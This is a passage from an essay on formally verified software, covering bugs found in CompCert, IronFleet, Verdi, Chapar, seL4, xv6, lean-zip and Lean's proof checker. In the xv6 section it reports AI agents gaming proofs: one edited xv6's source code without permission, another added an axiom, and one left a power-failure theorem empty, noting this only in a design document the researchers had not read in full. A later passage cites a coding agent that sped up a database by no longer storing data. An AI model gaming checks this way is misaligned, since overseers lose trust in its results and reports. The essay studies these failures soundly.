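Two more errors arose when a function needed a lot of memory for its variables. CompCert put the number −44,432 in an instruction field that holds only 16 bits. The fault was in the machine model, which put no limit on the number, so the proof held even though the processor has no such instruction. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong binary resulted. The team also found a handful of crashes, but no errors in CompCert's middle stages.

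Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of the preparation of C code. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

Yang and colleagues had designed Csmith to exercise optimizers, so its failure to find errors in CompCert's optimizer is strong evidence that the optimizer is correct. The tests are weaker evidence about parsing, because Csmith avoids unusual syntax, and no evidence about features Csmith didn't generate at the time, including floating-point numbers and recursion. Regehr, one of the Csmith team, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no bugs in either. But GCC miscompiled only one program in the first run, and neither GCC nor Clang, LLVM's C compiler, miscompiled any in the second. Years of testing and repair had brought the ordinary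 compilers almost level with CompCert on programs of this kind, though CompCert's theorem also covers programs that nobody has generated.

### The bugs found in CompCert since

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed the bugs known at the time and found none in the proven parts. Most were in the last stage, where unproven code expands compound instructions and prints the result. One version of CompCert for another processor turned a rarely used "nand" instruction into "and". A more serious bug affected the copying of memory blocks on four types of processor, where a faulty test for whether two registers were the same let CompCert produce wrong code without warning.

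Another group of bugs did no harm but shows how a valid proof can fail to guarantee correct code when the machine model is wrong. Some compound instructions overwrite registers that they use as scratch space. The model is supposed to list those registers, but the list was incomplete on several processors. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the missing registers. But if a programmer had added a common optimization, in which a function that calls no others doesn't save its return address, one of these instructions could have overwritten that address. The compiler would then have produced wrong code, "though all proofs would go through".

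Engineers who depend on CompCert can plan around a short list of unproven parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert for reactor protection systems. Framatome avoids CompCert's unproven extensions. To speed up its code, the engineers needed to improve memory copying, where the silent bug had been. They replaced most of the unproven expansion with a proven pass, which made the functions that route input signals 1.64 times as fast and also reduced the trusted base. They had not yet added the change to the production tools. In an earlier nuclear project, engineers also compared the finished binary with CompCert's assembly code to catch errors by the assembler or linker.

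### IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages and must stay consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. The protocols for this are hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar stores data under a weaker rule, causal consistency, which requires that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

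The researchers read the code and specifications, listed what each system assumed about its surroundings, and tested those assumptions. Their tools duplicated and reordered network messages, cut disk writes short and made the operating system return errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs already known from unproven systems. They found 16 in all:

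| System | Specification | Verification tools | Connecting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The shim layer, as the researchers call it, is the code that connects the proven program to the network and the disk. The proofs rely on assumptions about how it behaves. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. Suppose a client stores "NA" under one key and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network then delivers the first update again, the server restores "NA", and a third client can see the reply but not the request that prompted it, which Chapar's developers had proved could not happen.

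Verdi could lose data because it erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between left neither. If it failed to open the snapshot when restarting, even because of a temporary memory shortage, it treated the snapshot as missing and could respond as if nobody had ever stored anything. Nine of the 11 bugs in this group made servers crash or hang, which neither Verdi's nor Chapar's developers had tried to rule out.

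One of those crashes happened in code that Rocq had generated from a proven function. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover memory use. Oversized packets caused two of Verdi's bugs, whereas IronFleet's developers had proved that every message would fit in a network packet. IronFleet also had the fewest unproven components, which probably explains why it had no bugs in this group.

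### Specifications and tools that accepted too much

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The program did so anyway by recognizing repeated messages. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this off, and the altered program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with a simple counter's and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. The developers knew of the gap but did not regard it as a bug, because they interpreted the consistency property differently, and they added a comment to the code. An application writer who expected the usual guarantee would still have got wrong results from a program that met the specification.

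Chapar's error was simpler. A test program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. After finding the post, the program checked for the post again instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, the program that ran IronFleet's verification. When the automatic prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual summary and then a second message reporting the crash. NuBuild read only the summary, found no errors and built the binary. It would have accepted a program that asserted a falsehood. The researchers noticed because the prover supplied with IronFleet came with incompatible libraries and crashed every time it started. Another bug made the verifier report success when a user interrupted it. None of these bugs was in the code that reasons about proofs, but the researchers had not set out to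 test that code.

The researchers built tests that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One method was to damage the program deliberately and check whether verification failed. If it still passed, the specification might be missing something. In IronFleet, random damage reproduced the effect of the seven-line change after an average of 18 attempts in one function and about 8,000 in another.

### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

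The researchers found no protocol errors in the three systems during eight months of work that included a specific search for them. They counted 12 such errors in a year of bug reports from four widely used unproven systems, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing totals, because the unproven systems have far more features and users. The reports also show how much the proofs left out. Of the 555 bugs in them, 390 were in storage and management tools, most of which the three prototypes didn't have.

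Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol errors to redundancy. A proven component can violate its specified property only if the program has a bug and a second bug, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. Two honest mistakes will rarely match in this way, but a hostile author could look for a gap first and then write the program to exploit it, as the researchers did with their seven lines. With NuBuild, submitting a program that made the prover run out of memory might have been enough.

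The developers of CompCert and the three distributed systems were trying to write correct code, so neither testing campaign measured how well a proof protects against a malicious developer. Random testing would be a poor way to measure this, because a compiler that inserts malicious code into one chosen program could still translate all of Csmith's programs correctly. Monniaux and Boulmé note that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, but consider the risk to CompCert small because its designers were presumably honest.

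## seL4 and xv6, two operating systems proven down to machine code

CompCert's theorem ends at assembly code, and the programs CompCert compiles still depend on the operating system. A single kernel bug can invalidate every guarantee about the programs running on it. The proofs of two operating systems, seL4 and xv6, reach the machine code. Specialists spent about 20 person-years on the proof of seL4's C code, published in 2009, and extended it to the binary in 2013. In 2026, two researchers at MIT directed AI agents that produced a proof of xv6 in 102 days.

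### seL4 from specification to C

seL4 is a microkernel. It contains little beyond the code that must run with full privileges, and it leaves file systems and almost all device drivers to ordinary programs. It consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who developed and proved it, explain in *seL4* how they used Isabelle to connect three descriptions of the kernel.

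The abstract specification defines what each operation does but not how. Its scheduler, for example, may pick any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification adds the method, in which threads have priorities and take turns. The C code implements that method with queues in memory.

The developers proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that everything the lower one can do is something the higher one permits. They defined a relation R between the states of the two systems and proved this for every step:

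*If R links the lower state s to the higher state σ, and the lower system can move from s to s′, then the higher system can move from σ to some σ′ that R links to s′.*

Therefore, if the two systems start in states linked by R, every run of the lower system, however long, has a matching run of the higher one. R requires everything users can see to be identical in both. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The model represents user programs as steps that may change anything the program can access, in any way, so the theorem covers hostile programs too. This means no program can crash the kernel. The developers also proved that every call to the kernel finishes.

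The proof was 200,000 lines long. About 11 of the 20 person-years went into seL4 itself and the other 9 into tools and libraries, whereas designing and writing the kernel took two and a half. In the step between the two specifications, 80 percent of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that every kernel operation must preserve, for example that each link in a list of threads points back to the right neighbour. Invariants take a lot of work to prove because code anywhere in the kernel could break them. When the developers added a feature that changed less than 5 percent of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year.

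The proof step from the executable specification to C also exposed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated analysis found only 16 of them. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or created security holes.

The developers designed seL4 to make the proof feasible. The verified version runs on a single processor and ignores interrupts while the kernel is working, except at a few chosen points, so two pieces of kernel code never run at once. The developers also avoided some ordinary features of C, such as taking the address of a local variable. They still had to assume that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct.

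### Matching seL4's binary to its source

Sewell, Myreen and Klein's *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013) removed the compiler from the seL4 proof's list of assumptions. They had tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, but CompCert's definition of C, written in Rocq, might have differed from the one behind the seL4 proof in Isabelle. The risk was greatest where kernel code deliberately breaks the rules of C. They kept the ordinary compiler, GCC, and proved that the particular binary it produced matched the source.

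They began by lifting the machine code into logic. One of their examples is a C function that returns (i + j) / 2 for two unsigned 32-bit integers. GCC compiles it to three instructions, which add the two registers, shift the sum right by one bit and return. A tool in the proof assistant HOL4 turns these into a mathematical function:

*avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) shifted right by one bit*

The tool also proves that those three instructions have exactly this effect, according to a detailed model of the ARM processor that Cambridge researchers had tested against real chips.

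Next, Sewell and colleagues translated the C code and the lifted machine code into the same simple language. A program in this language is a graph whose nodes update a variable, choose a branch or call a function, and memory is treated as another variable. They proved in Isabelle that the translation of the C code was faithful. Where C forbids something, such as using a null pointer, the graph has a branch leading to an error. The 2009 proof had already established that seL4 never takes those branches.

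Finally, automatic solvers compared the two graphs one function at a time to check whether any input could make the results differ. In the example, the results match for all values of i and j, even when they are wrong. If i and j are both 2³¹, the sum wraps around to 0 and both versions return 0 instead of 2³¹. The comparison establishes only that the binary does what the C code does. Whether the C code is right depends on the refinement proofs above it.

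Loops need more work, because a solver cannot follow a path that may repeat any number of times. The software searched for a point in each version's loop where the two versions could be compared, and then proved by induction that they match on every pass. For most of the 43 loops, the first plausible candidate worked, but one took 84 attempts.

At GCC's first optimization level, the solvers proved 234 of 260 functions in 59 minutes. Of the other 26, 21 were hardware-interface functions that the original proof had also left out, three were start-up functions with nested loops, which the method could not handle, and two were functions from an optional fast path that contained hardware operations. At the second level, seL4's usual setting, the solvers proved only 145 functions. Compiling at the first level to get the fuller guarantee made the kernel 15 to 20 percent slower.

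The comparison found no compiler bugs, but it found places where the proof's model of C differed from GCC's. For example, the tool that read the source into Isabelle treated certain types as 32 bits long, while GCC made them shorter. Sewell and colleagues changed the source to remove the difference.

### What seL4's users still have to trust

For the functions that passed, users no longer have to trust GCC, the linker or the tool that reads C into Isabelle. Sewell and Myreen (2013) write in *Half talk* that the link to the binary guards against a broken compiler, a wrong formal definition of C, and a weak C standard. The proof's definition of C does not have to agree with the standard. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that if the compiler and the definition share a defect, the comparison succeeds and the rest of the proof takes the defect into account.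 If a compiler deliberately planted extra behaviour in one of these functions, the comparison would fail unless the only difference was in timing.

Some of that trust moved to other tools. The step from lifted machine code to graph was not proven, so users have to trust it, along with the solvers, which are large and highly optimized. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an effort to repeat the result with more dependable tools. Users must also trust the import of the binary into HOL4 and the program that loads the kernel into memory.

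The machine model also omits caches, the start-up process and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), in which a processor keeps recently used memory addresses. It describes devices and the switch between programs only roughly. It doesn't model time either, so the seL4 team's later proof that the kernel blocks unauthorized flows of information does not rule out leaks through timing.

Klein and colleagues report one test of whether these assumptions are realistic. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter ran a Linux system on top of seL4. Professional attackers received full control of it but could not break out or disturb the rest of the helicopter's mission computer. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's test vehicles.

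### xv6 and the MachCSL framework

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, with processes, files, pipes and a command shell. Its kernel consists of 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. Its authors did not design it for verification. It runs on several processor cores at once and accepts interrupts while its own code is running, which seL4's designers had avoided.

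*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves its theorem directly about the bytes of the xv6 binary instead of the C code. The compiler, assembler and linker therefore don't have to be trusted, but the proof has to handle whatever code they produce. For example, xv6 finds a record's position in a table by dividing the difference between two addresses by 360, the size of a record. GCC replaces the division with a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication by a 64-bit number that acts as the inverse of 45. This works only when the difference is an exact multiple of 360, so the proof has to show that it always is.

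The foundation is a description of RISC-V, an open processor design, written in a language called Sail. RISC-V International, which maintains the design, adopted it as the formal specification. The description breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as fetching it, translating addresses and checking for interrupts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, a disk controller, serial ports, an interrupt controller and the power supply. Any of eight cores or any device may take the next step.

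Nobody could examine all the possible orderings one by one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework, MachCSL, avoids this with concurrent separation logic, in which a proof about a piece of code must own every register and memory location that the code uses. Suppose two cores each add one to a shared counter. The machine code loads the value, adds one and stores the result. If both cores load the value before either stores, one addition is lost. A lock prevents this, and the proof gives the lock an invariant:

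*Either the lock word is 0 and the lock owns the counter, or the lock word is 1 and it does not.*

To take the lock, a core uses an indivisible instruction that writes 1 to the lock word and returns the old value. If the old value was 0, the core receives ownership of the counter. The proof can then treat the load, the addition and the store as if no other core existed, but ownership of the counter must return to the lock before the core releases the lock. A general theorem combines these local proofs into one about the whole machine that holds for every ordering of steps.

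Devices follow the same rules. A disk controller reads and writes memory on its own while the cores are running, so when the driver sends a request, it also hands over ownership of the memory the controller will use. The controller returns ownership when the request is complete.

In the model, power can fail between any two steps, which resets memory but preserves the disk. xv6 protects its files by writing changes to a log and then writing a header that marks them as complete. The header's block spans two disk sectors, and the disk guarantees only that each sector is written whole. The header occupies the first 124 bytes of the block, so it fits in one sector, and a crash leaves either the old header or the new one intact.

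### The theorem about xv6

The kernel provably preserves all its invariants in every possible run, even when it runs programs that nobody has verified. Among other things, programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent after a power failure. To prove this, the agents had to consider every instruction that an unverified program might execute, and they discovered one that lets an ordinary program put a processor core to sleep.

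The theorem about the whole system limits what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The theorem covers the kernel, the shell and the echo program together, as well as several other commands, pipes and files that survive a reboot. It does not cover the console output after a user overwrites the shell, although the kernel remains intact.

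A system that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does print. The theorem does not guarantee that any program makes progress, or that one process's secrets cannot leak to another.

### How the agents worked

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced nearly all the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words, and Claude ran for 2,153 hours in total. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a fifth of them generated by conversion tools. The researchers did not inspect the proofs, because Rocq checked them.

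The researchers did have to supply most of the ideas. The agents were good at proving a function once it had a clear specification, but poor at inventing abstractions and deciding which code should own which data. At first the agents specified the file system in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that they could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them introduce the notions of a file and a directory. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a result, and the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal.

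The agents also took some shortcuts that should be harmless according to the argument for ignoring the author. A bug elsewhere in xv6 made it impossible to prove the function that allocates space for a new file. On one attempt, an agent changed xv6's source code so that the proof would go through. The researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to change the official copy. On another attempt, an agent added the missing fact as an axiom, which showed up in an automatic report of the theorem's axioms. Rocq would have accepted both proofs, so the safeguards were control over the code the theorem described and the axioms it assumed.

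A third problem was harder to detect. For a time, the theorem about power failures was empty because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it near the end, when they asked the agent to archive the finished projects and it replied that the one on power failures was unfinished.

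Specifications of individual functions matter less because they do not appear in the final theorem. If an agent writes one that is too weak, a later proof that depends on it should fail.

### Bugs in xv6

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, 10 in the kernel and one in the text-search program, grep. Ordinary testing would rarely trigger most of them. If a user created enough links to one file, the file's link counter overflowed, and deleting a link then crashed the kernel. Another bug appeared only if one process created a file during the brief time another was deleting one. A third could make a core run leftover instructions from an old program after starting a new one, because RISC-V does not require a core's instruction cache to reflect changes in memory.

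Two routes for printing to the serial port each had a valid proof. When the agents tried to combine them, the proofs conflicted because each required ownership of the port. The conflict was real, since using both routes at once could overflow the port's buffer.

Writing the specifications also exposed a bug. A request to kill process number 0, which does not exist, marked an unused entry in the process table, so that some future process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's invariants, but the researchers noticed it because an accurate specification would have had to include it.

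### Errors in the machine model

Two more bugs were in the description of the processor and its translation. The first was in the official Sail model. A processor finds a program's memory through a page table, and it marks an entry when the program uses the corresponding page. The model wrote the marked entry back without checking that it was still valid. If one core had just deleted the entry to free the page, another core could restore it, and a program could regain access to memory that the kernel had taken away. The Sail developers agreed this was an error.

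The second was in the tool that converts the Sail model into Lean. In Sail, evaluating "A and B" stops if A is false. The Lean version evaluated B anyway and applied any changes B made to the processor's state. An agent discovered this while translating the finished proof from Rocq to Lean. The Rocq proof used a different converter without this fault, but it depends just as much on its converter being right, because the theorem is about the converted model, which can be wrong even if the official Sail model is correct.

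Neither error was in xv6 or its proof, and a proof checker could not have caught either, because it takes the definition of the machine as given. The first was found because the faulty model allowed something that a correct processor would not do, which made a necessary fact about page tables impossible to prove. The opposite error, in which the model forbids something that real hardware does, is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier and nobody notices.

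Kaashoek and Zeldovich made errors of this kind in their own models. Their model disk at first carried out requests in the order it received them, but the emulated disk could reorder them. Their model of shared memory made every write visible to all cores at once, though real processors can delay this. They found both errors by running 77 short test programs on an emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and checking whether the model allowed each result. The tests revealed 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless. After correcting the models, the researchers and agents had to revise the proofs.

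At least one discrepancy remains. The Sail model gives the TLB exactly 64 entries and a fixed rule for replacing them, but the emulator kept an entry that the model would have discarded. Hardware that keeps old entries longer could in principle expose a mistake that the model hides. Kaashoek and Zeldovich would prefer a model that allowed any TLB design, but did not attempt to write one.

### Comparing the two proofs

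| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Every kernel operation follows a full specification | The kernel keeps its invariants, and the console shows only permitted output |
| Kernel calls always finish | Proven | Not proven |
| Processor cores | 1 | 8 |
| Assembly and start-up code | Assumed correct | Proven |
| Devices and power failure | Mostly outside the model | In the model |
| Link to the binary | Solvers compare it with the C code | The theorem is about the binary |
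| Labour | About 20 person-years for the C proof | 102 days for two researchers with AI agents |

Each theorem is stronger than the other in some respects. seL4's abstract specification describes everything a user can observe about each kernel operation, and further security theorems can build on the proof. The xv6 theorem covers far more of the machine and also the programs a user runs at the console, but its guarantee at that level is narrower.

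This also makes it hard to say how much labour the AI saved. Two people worked for 102 days, or little more than half a person-year, while the part of the 2009 proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. But the seL4 team had to develop many of its methods, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on an existing processor model and Iris, an established framework for concurrent separation logic. Even so, two people probably could not have written more than a million lines of proof by hand in that time.

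The agents also made it practical to maintain proofs that depend on addresses in the binary. Any edit to xv6 can move addresses throughout the binary and break proofs unrelated to the edit. This happened 26 times. The typical repair took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts, and the longest took about 12 hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would have been willing to make these repairs after every recompilation. The repairs were mostly mechanical, so their times are not comparable with the person-year that seL4's developers once spent on a change to the kernel's design.

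The xv6 proof is long, but people have to read much less than the proof checker has to check. The console theorem depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, which describe the memory, the devices and the permitted output. It also depends on about 21,000 lines of the processor model in Rocq. Users also have to trust Rocq's proof checker, the converter from Sail, the command that lists the axioms, and a script that copies the binary into Rocq.

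## lean-zip, a compression library written and proven by AI

zlib is a widely used C library that compresses data and restores it. In February 2026, Claude rewrote it in Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The xv6 proof needed two experts to supply most of the ideas, but Claude produced the new library, lean-zip, with little guidance.

### How Claude wrote and proved it

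Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the experiment. As de Moura describes it, Claude first wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core. It passed the C library's existing tests, and Claude then stated and proved theorems about the code. De Moura's method also calls for a fast version, which was still in progress when he wrote. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and used no tools built for the task.

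*Why Lean?* (2026), which includes a case study of the project, reports about 660 sessions with Claude between 19 February and 22 April. Writing the decompressor took 4 sessions and proving it correct took 25. The compressor and the proofs about the complete round trip took about 80. By the end, the specifications and proofs filled 20,606 lines.

Morrison decided what to prove and diagnosed the most serious failures. In the workflow de Moura describes, a person states a property and the AI turns it into a formula.

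### The main theorem

In ordinary notation, the first version of the theorem was:

*For every byte array data and every level, if data has fewer than 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes, then decompressSingle(compress(data, level)) = ok data.*

A byte array can hold the contents of any file. The level controls how hard the compressor works. Users normally choose a level from 0 to 9, but the theorem covers all 256 values that fit in a byte. "ok data" means that the decompressor returns exactly the original bytes without reporting an error. Claude proved similar theorems for gzip, a related format, and for DEFLATE on its own.

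The theorem applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produces, so it does not constrain how the decompressor handles files from other software or from an attacker. It also does not cover speed, memory use or compressed size.

De Moura called the one-gigabyte limit a by-product of the proof. Claude had given a function a budget of steps, known as fuel, and the limit kept the data within that budget. *Why Lean?* instead describes the limit as a deliberate guard against zip bombs, small files that expand until they fill a computer's memory. De Moura's May talk *Lean* (2026) still showed the fixed limit. By 4 June, slides from Lean's developers showed a new version in which the caller sets a maximum output size for the decompressor, and the theorem holds for any data that fits within it. The new limit does guard against zip bombs.

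In March, before this change, the theorem excluded inputs of a gigabyte or more, but de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) described the code as proved "for every possible input".

### A compressor that stores data unchanged

A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem if the decompressor did the same. *An implementation of Deflate in Coq* (Senjak and Hofmann, 2016), which describes an earlier verified library for the same format, shows that even a faulty compressor can be made to satisfy a round-trip requirement. A wrapper compresses the data, decompresses the result and compares it with the original. If the two match, the wrapper keeps the compressed version. Otherwise, it stores the original and marks it as uncompressed.

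Senjak and Hofmann answer that the format matters as well as the round trip. Someone opening an archive in 50 years may have no machine that can run today's decompressor, but could write a new one from a precise description of the format.

Even a library that follows the format may not compress anything. DEFLATE allows a file to contain uncompressed blocks, and lean-zip uses them at level 0. A library that used them at every level would satisfy the theorem and produce valid files but never make anything smaller, and only measuring the output can reveal this.

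A worse failure is possible if the compressor and decompressor share a mistake about the format. DEFLATE gives common symbols short codes and rare ones longer codes. To save space, a file can record only the length of each code, and the decompressor works out the codes from the lengths. The standard states two rules for doing this. Codes of the same length must be consecutive, in the order of their symbols, and shorter codes must come before longer ones. Suppose four symbols have codes of lengths 1, 3, 3 and 3. Both of these assignments follow the two rules:

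| Symbol | Correct code | Incorrect code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 101 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 111 |

The incorrect assignment skips 100. Senjak and Hofmann added a condition to their specification to exclude such gaps. If a compressor and decompressor both used the incorrect codes, every round trip would succeed, but other programs could not read the files correctly.

### What connects lean-zip to the published format

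Some of lean-zip's other theorems describe the compressed data. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a guide for AI agents that uses lean-zip's theorem names, explains how they fit together. The specification includes a simple decoder that reads a list of bits. For each block, it reads one bit that marks whether the block is the last, two bits that give its type, and then the contents. For each compression method, theorems establish which bits the compressor writes and that fewer than eight bits of padding follow them. Further theorems show that the decoder recovers the data from those bits and leaves only the padding.

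*Why Lean?* lists several more theorems. One shows that lean-zip's practical bit reader, which keeps track of its position in a byte array, always agrees with the list of bits. Another shows that no code is the beginning of a different code, so the decompressor can tell where each one ends. A third shows that the compressor never runs out of codes of a given length. All three properties are useful, but the incorrect codes in the table also have the last two.

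A matching mistake could therefore survive in the specification, and a person has to compare the specification with the published standard to rule that out. Senjak and Hofmann made this kind of mistake in an early version of their specification, which accepted a combination of bits that DEFLATE forbids. They tried to keep their definitions short enough to check by reading, proved small examples, and tested their programs against the C version of zlib. Passing the C library's tests is important evidence for lean-zip because those tests did not come from Claude's specification.

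Theorems can also cover files that no trusted compressor produced. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes building a decompressor in Lean for a newer format, Zstandard, but no compressor, so there was no round trip to prove. The decompressor moves through a table of states. Each state supplies a symbol, a number of bits to read and a base number, and adding the bits to the base number gives the next state. Language models proved that the next state is always in the table, whatever bits the file contains. They also proved that, for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states can lead to that next state. Proofs like these took about 20 minutes, though the models had to change the code that builds the table to make the proofs easier.

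### Optimizing lean-zip

Claude's first version set a fixed guarantee that later versions had to meet. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly changed lean-zip to make it faster, with Lean checking the proof after each change. In one published benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

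People do not have to inspect every optimization for lost data, as long as the theorem and the definitions behind it stay the same. But an agent asked only for speed could store all the data uncompressed and still prove that decompression returns the original. Lorica had recently written about a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. A benchmark for lean-zip needs to measure output size as well as speed.

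### The fuzzing campaign of April 2026

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) used another Claude agent to attack lean-zip. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up if it learned that the code was verified. Gopinathan also removed the package's links to the C version of zlib.

The agent ran 16 copies of a fuzzer in parallel on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives. It used AFL++ to generate inputs, and AddressSanitizer, Valgrind and UBSan to detect memory errors and undefined behaviour. It also wrote 48 malicious files based on known types of zlib vulnerabilities.

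The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They found four inputs that caused crashes, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The C library, zlib, has had such errors. According to the change list in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, one function in versions 1.2.8 to 1.3.2 could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. Claude Opus 5.5 found another error, which could write uninitialized memory into a compressed file.

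Lean itself prevents most memory errors, whereas the round-trip theorem places no condition on memory and so does not explain lean-zip's result. To read an item from an array, a Lean program can check the position while it runs or include a proof that the position is valid. In ImperialViolet's decompressor, for example, the code that reads the first byte of a block comes with a proof that the block is not empty. A version of zlib in another memory-safe language might also have passed. The campaign is good evidence that Lean prevents memory errors in application code, but weaker evidence that lean-zip returns the right data, because the tools looked for crashes and memory errors.

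### Two bugs outside the proof

The most serious bug was in Lean's runtime, a library that allocates memory and reads files for every compiled Lean program. Lean's compiler translates a program into C, which runs with the runtime. lean-zip's theorem is about functions as Lean's logic defines them, and its proof does not cover the compiler or the runtime.

To make a byte array with room for n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then copied data from the file into this space as though it had room for n bytes, and could overwrite whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long could trigger the bug.

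Every version of Lean 4 had this bug. Its developers fixed it on 14 April, according to the release notes for Lean (2026), and the request now fails with an out-of-memory error. They also added checks to similar calculations, which should turn any other overflow into a crash. They released the same fix for an older version of Lean that day.

The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which took the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and tried to read that many bytes without checking whether the archive contained them. Another 156-byte file, whose header gave a size of several exabytes, made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the size first. Claude had proved nothing about the archive reader. Both attacks relied on the same unchecked number, so one check in lean-zip would have stopped both, but the runtime bug would have remained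 for other Lean programs.

### Whether the proof failed

Commenters on the discussion site Hacker News argued about Gopinathan's title after bumbledraven (2026) posted *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. One commenter, ctmnt, objected that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proven code. On this reading, the proof held for the code it covered. Fixing the overflow in the runtime requires no change to the proof. The runtime is also separate from Lean's proof checker, where a soundness bug could have cast doubt on the theorem.

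Others replied that people run the whole program, so someone whose money is stolen through a buffer overflow is just as badly off if the faulty code was in the runtime. They thought that anyone who advertises a program as formally verified should expect others to test all of it.

The first reading is right about the theorem, and the second about what users have to trust. Gopinathan had introduced lean-zip as "verified as correct end to end", a claim the theorem didn't support. The distinction matters even more if users don't trust the author, because an author who knew about the overflow could have written a Lean program with a valid proof that overwrote memory when it ran.

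Still, a shared runtime lets many people test the same code, and one repair fixes every program once its developers rebuild it. The same is true of the proof checker, but the runtime has to handle hostile files while the program is running.

Users must also check that they are running the proven functions. In March 2026, the package's description, *lean-zip* by kim-em (Morrison's account name), presented it as a way to use the C versions of zlib and Zstandard from Lean. Its examples call Zlib.compress, whereas the theorem is about ZlibEncode.compress. A program that calls the C library gets no guarantee from the Lean proof, even though both come in the same package. According to the description, the streaming functions also put no limit on output size.

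### Avoiding the Lean runtime

Developers can use Lean for proofs without putting its compiler and runtime into the final product. Amazon did this with SampCert, verified software that generates random noise to protect privacy in data analysis. Lean's developers explain that a separate tool converts the proven Lean code into the deployed version, so users have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

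Another approach is to verify existing C code. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents did this for parts of liblzma, another compression library. They proved that 22 functions are memory-safe and that each function's result, if it returns one, matches a mathematical model. People kept control of the models and specifications, and Rocq checked the proofs. The work also exposed undefined behaviour in the C code when a decoder received no input. The proofs do not depend on Lean's runtime, but they assume that each function's caller meets the stated conditions and that code outside the proofs behaves as specified.

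## The 2026 bugs in Lean's proof checker and the verified checkers that followed

lean-zip's theorem is only as reliable as Lean's proof checker, which Lean's developers call the kernel. Lean has a statement named False that is supposed to have no proof, and the rules of its logic let anyone who has proved False derive any other statement. A soundness bug that lets the checker accept a proof of False therefore lets an untrusted author "prove" that any program meets any specification.

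People had found very few such bugs in Lean before 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. In March, Stérin used Claude to search for soundness bugs and obtained seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant behind CompCert and the xv6 proof. The search found none in Lean's official checker, but it found some in the independent checkers that people had written to check Lean proofs a second time.

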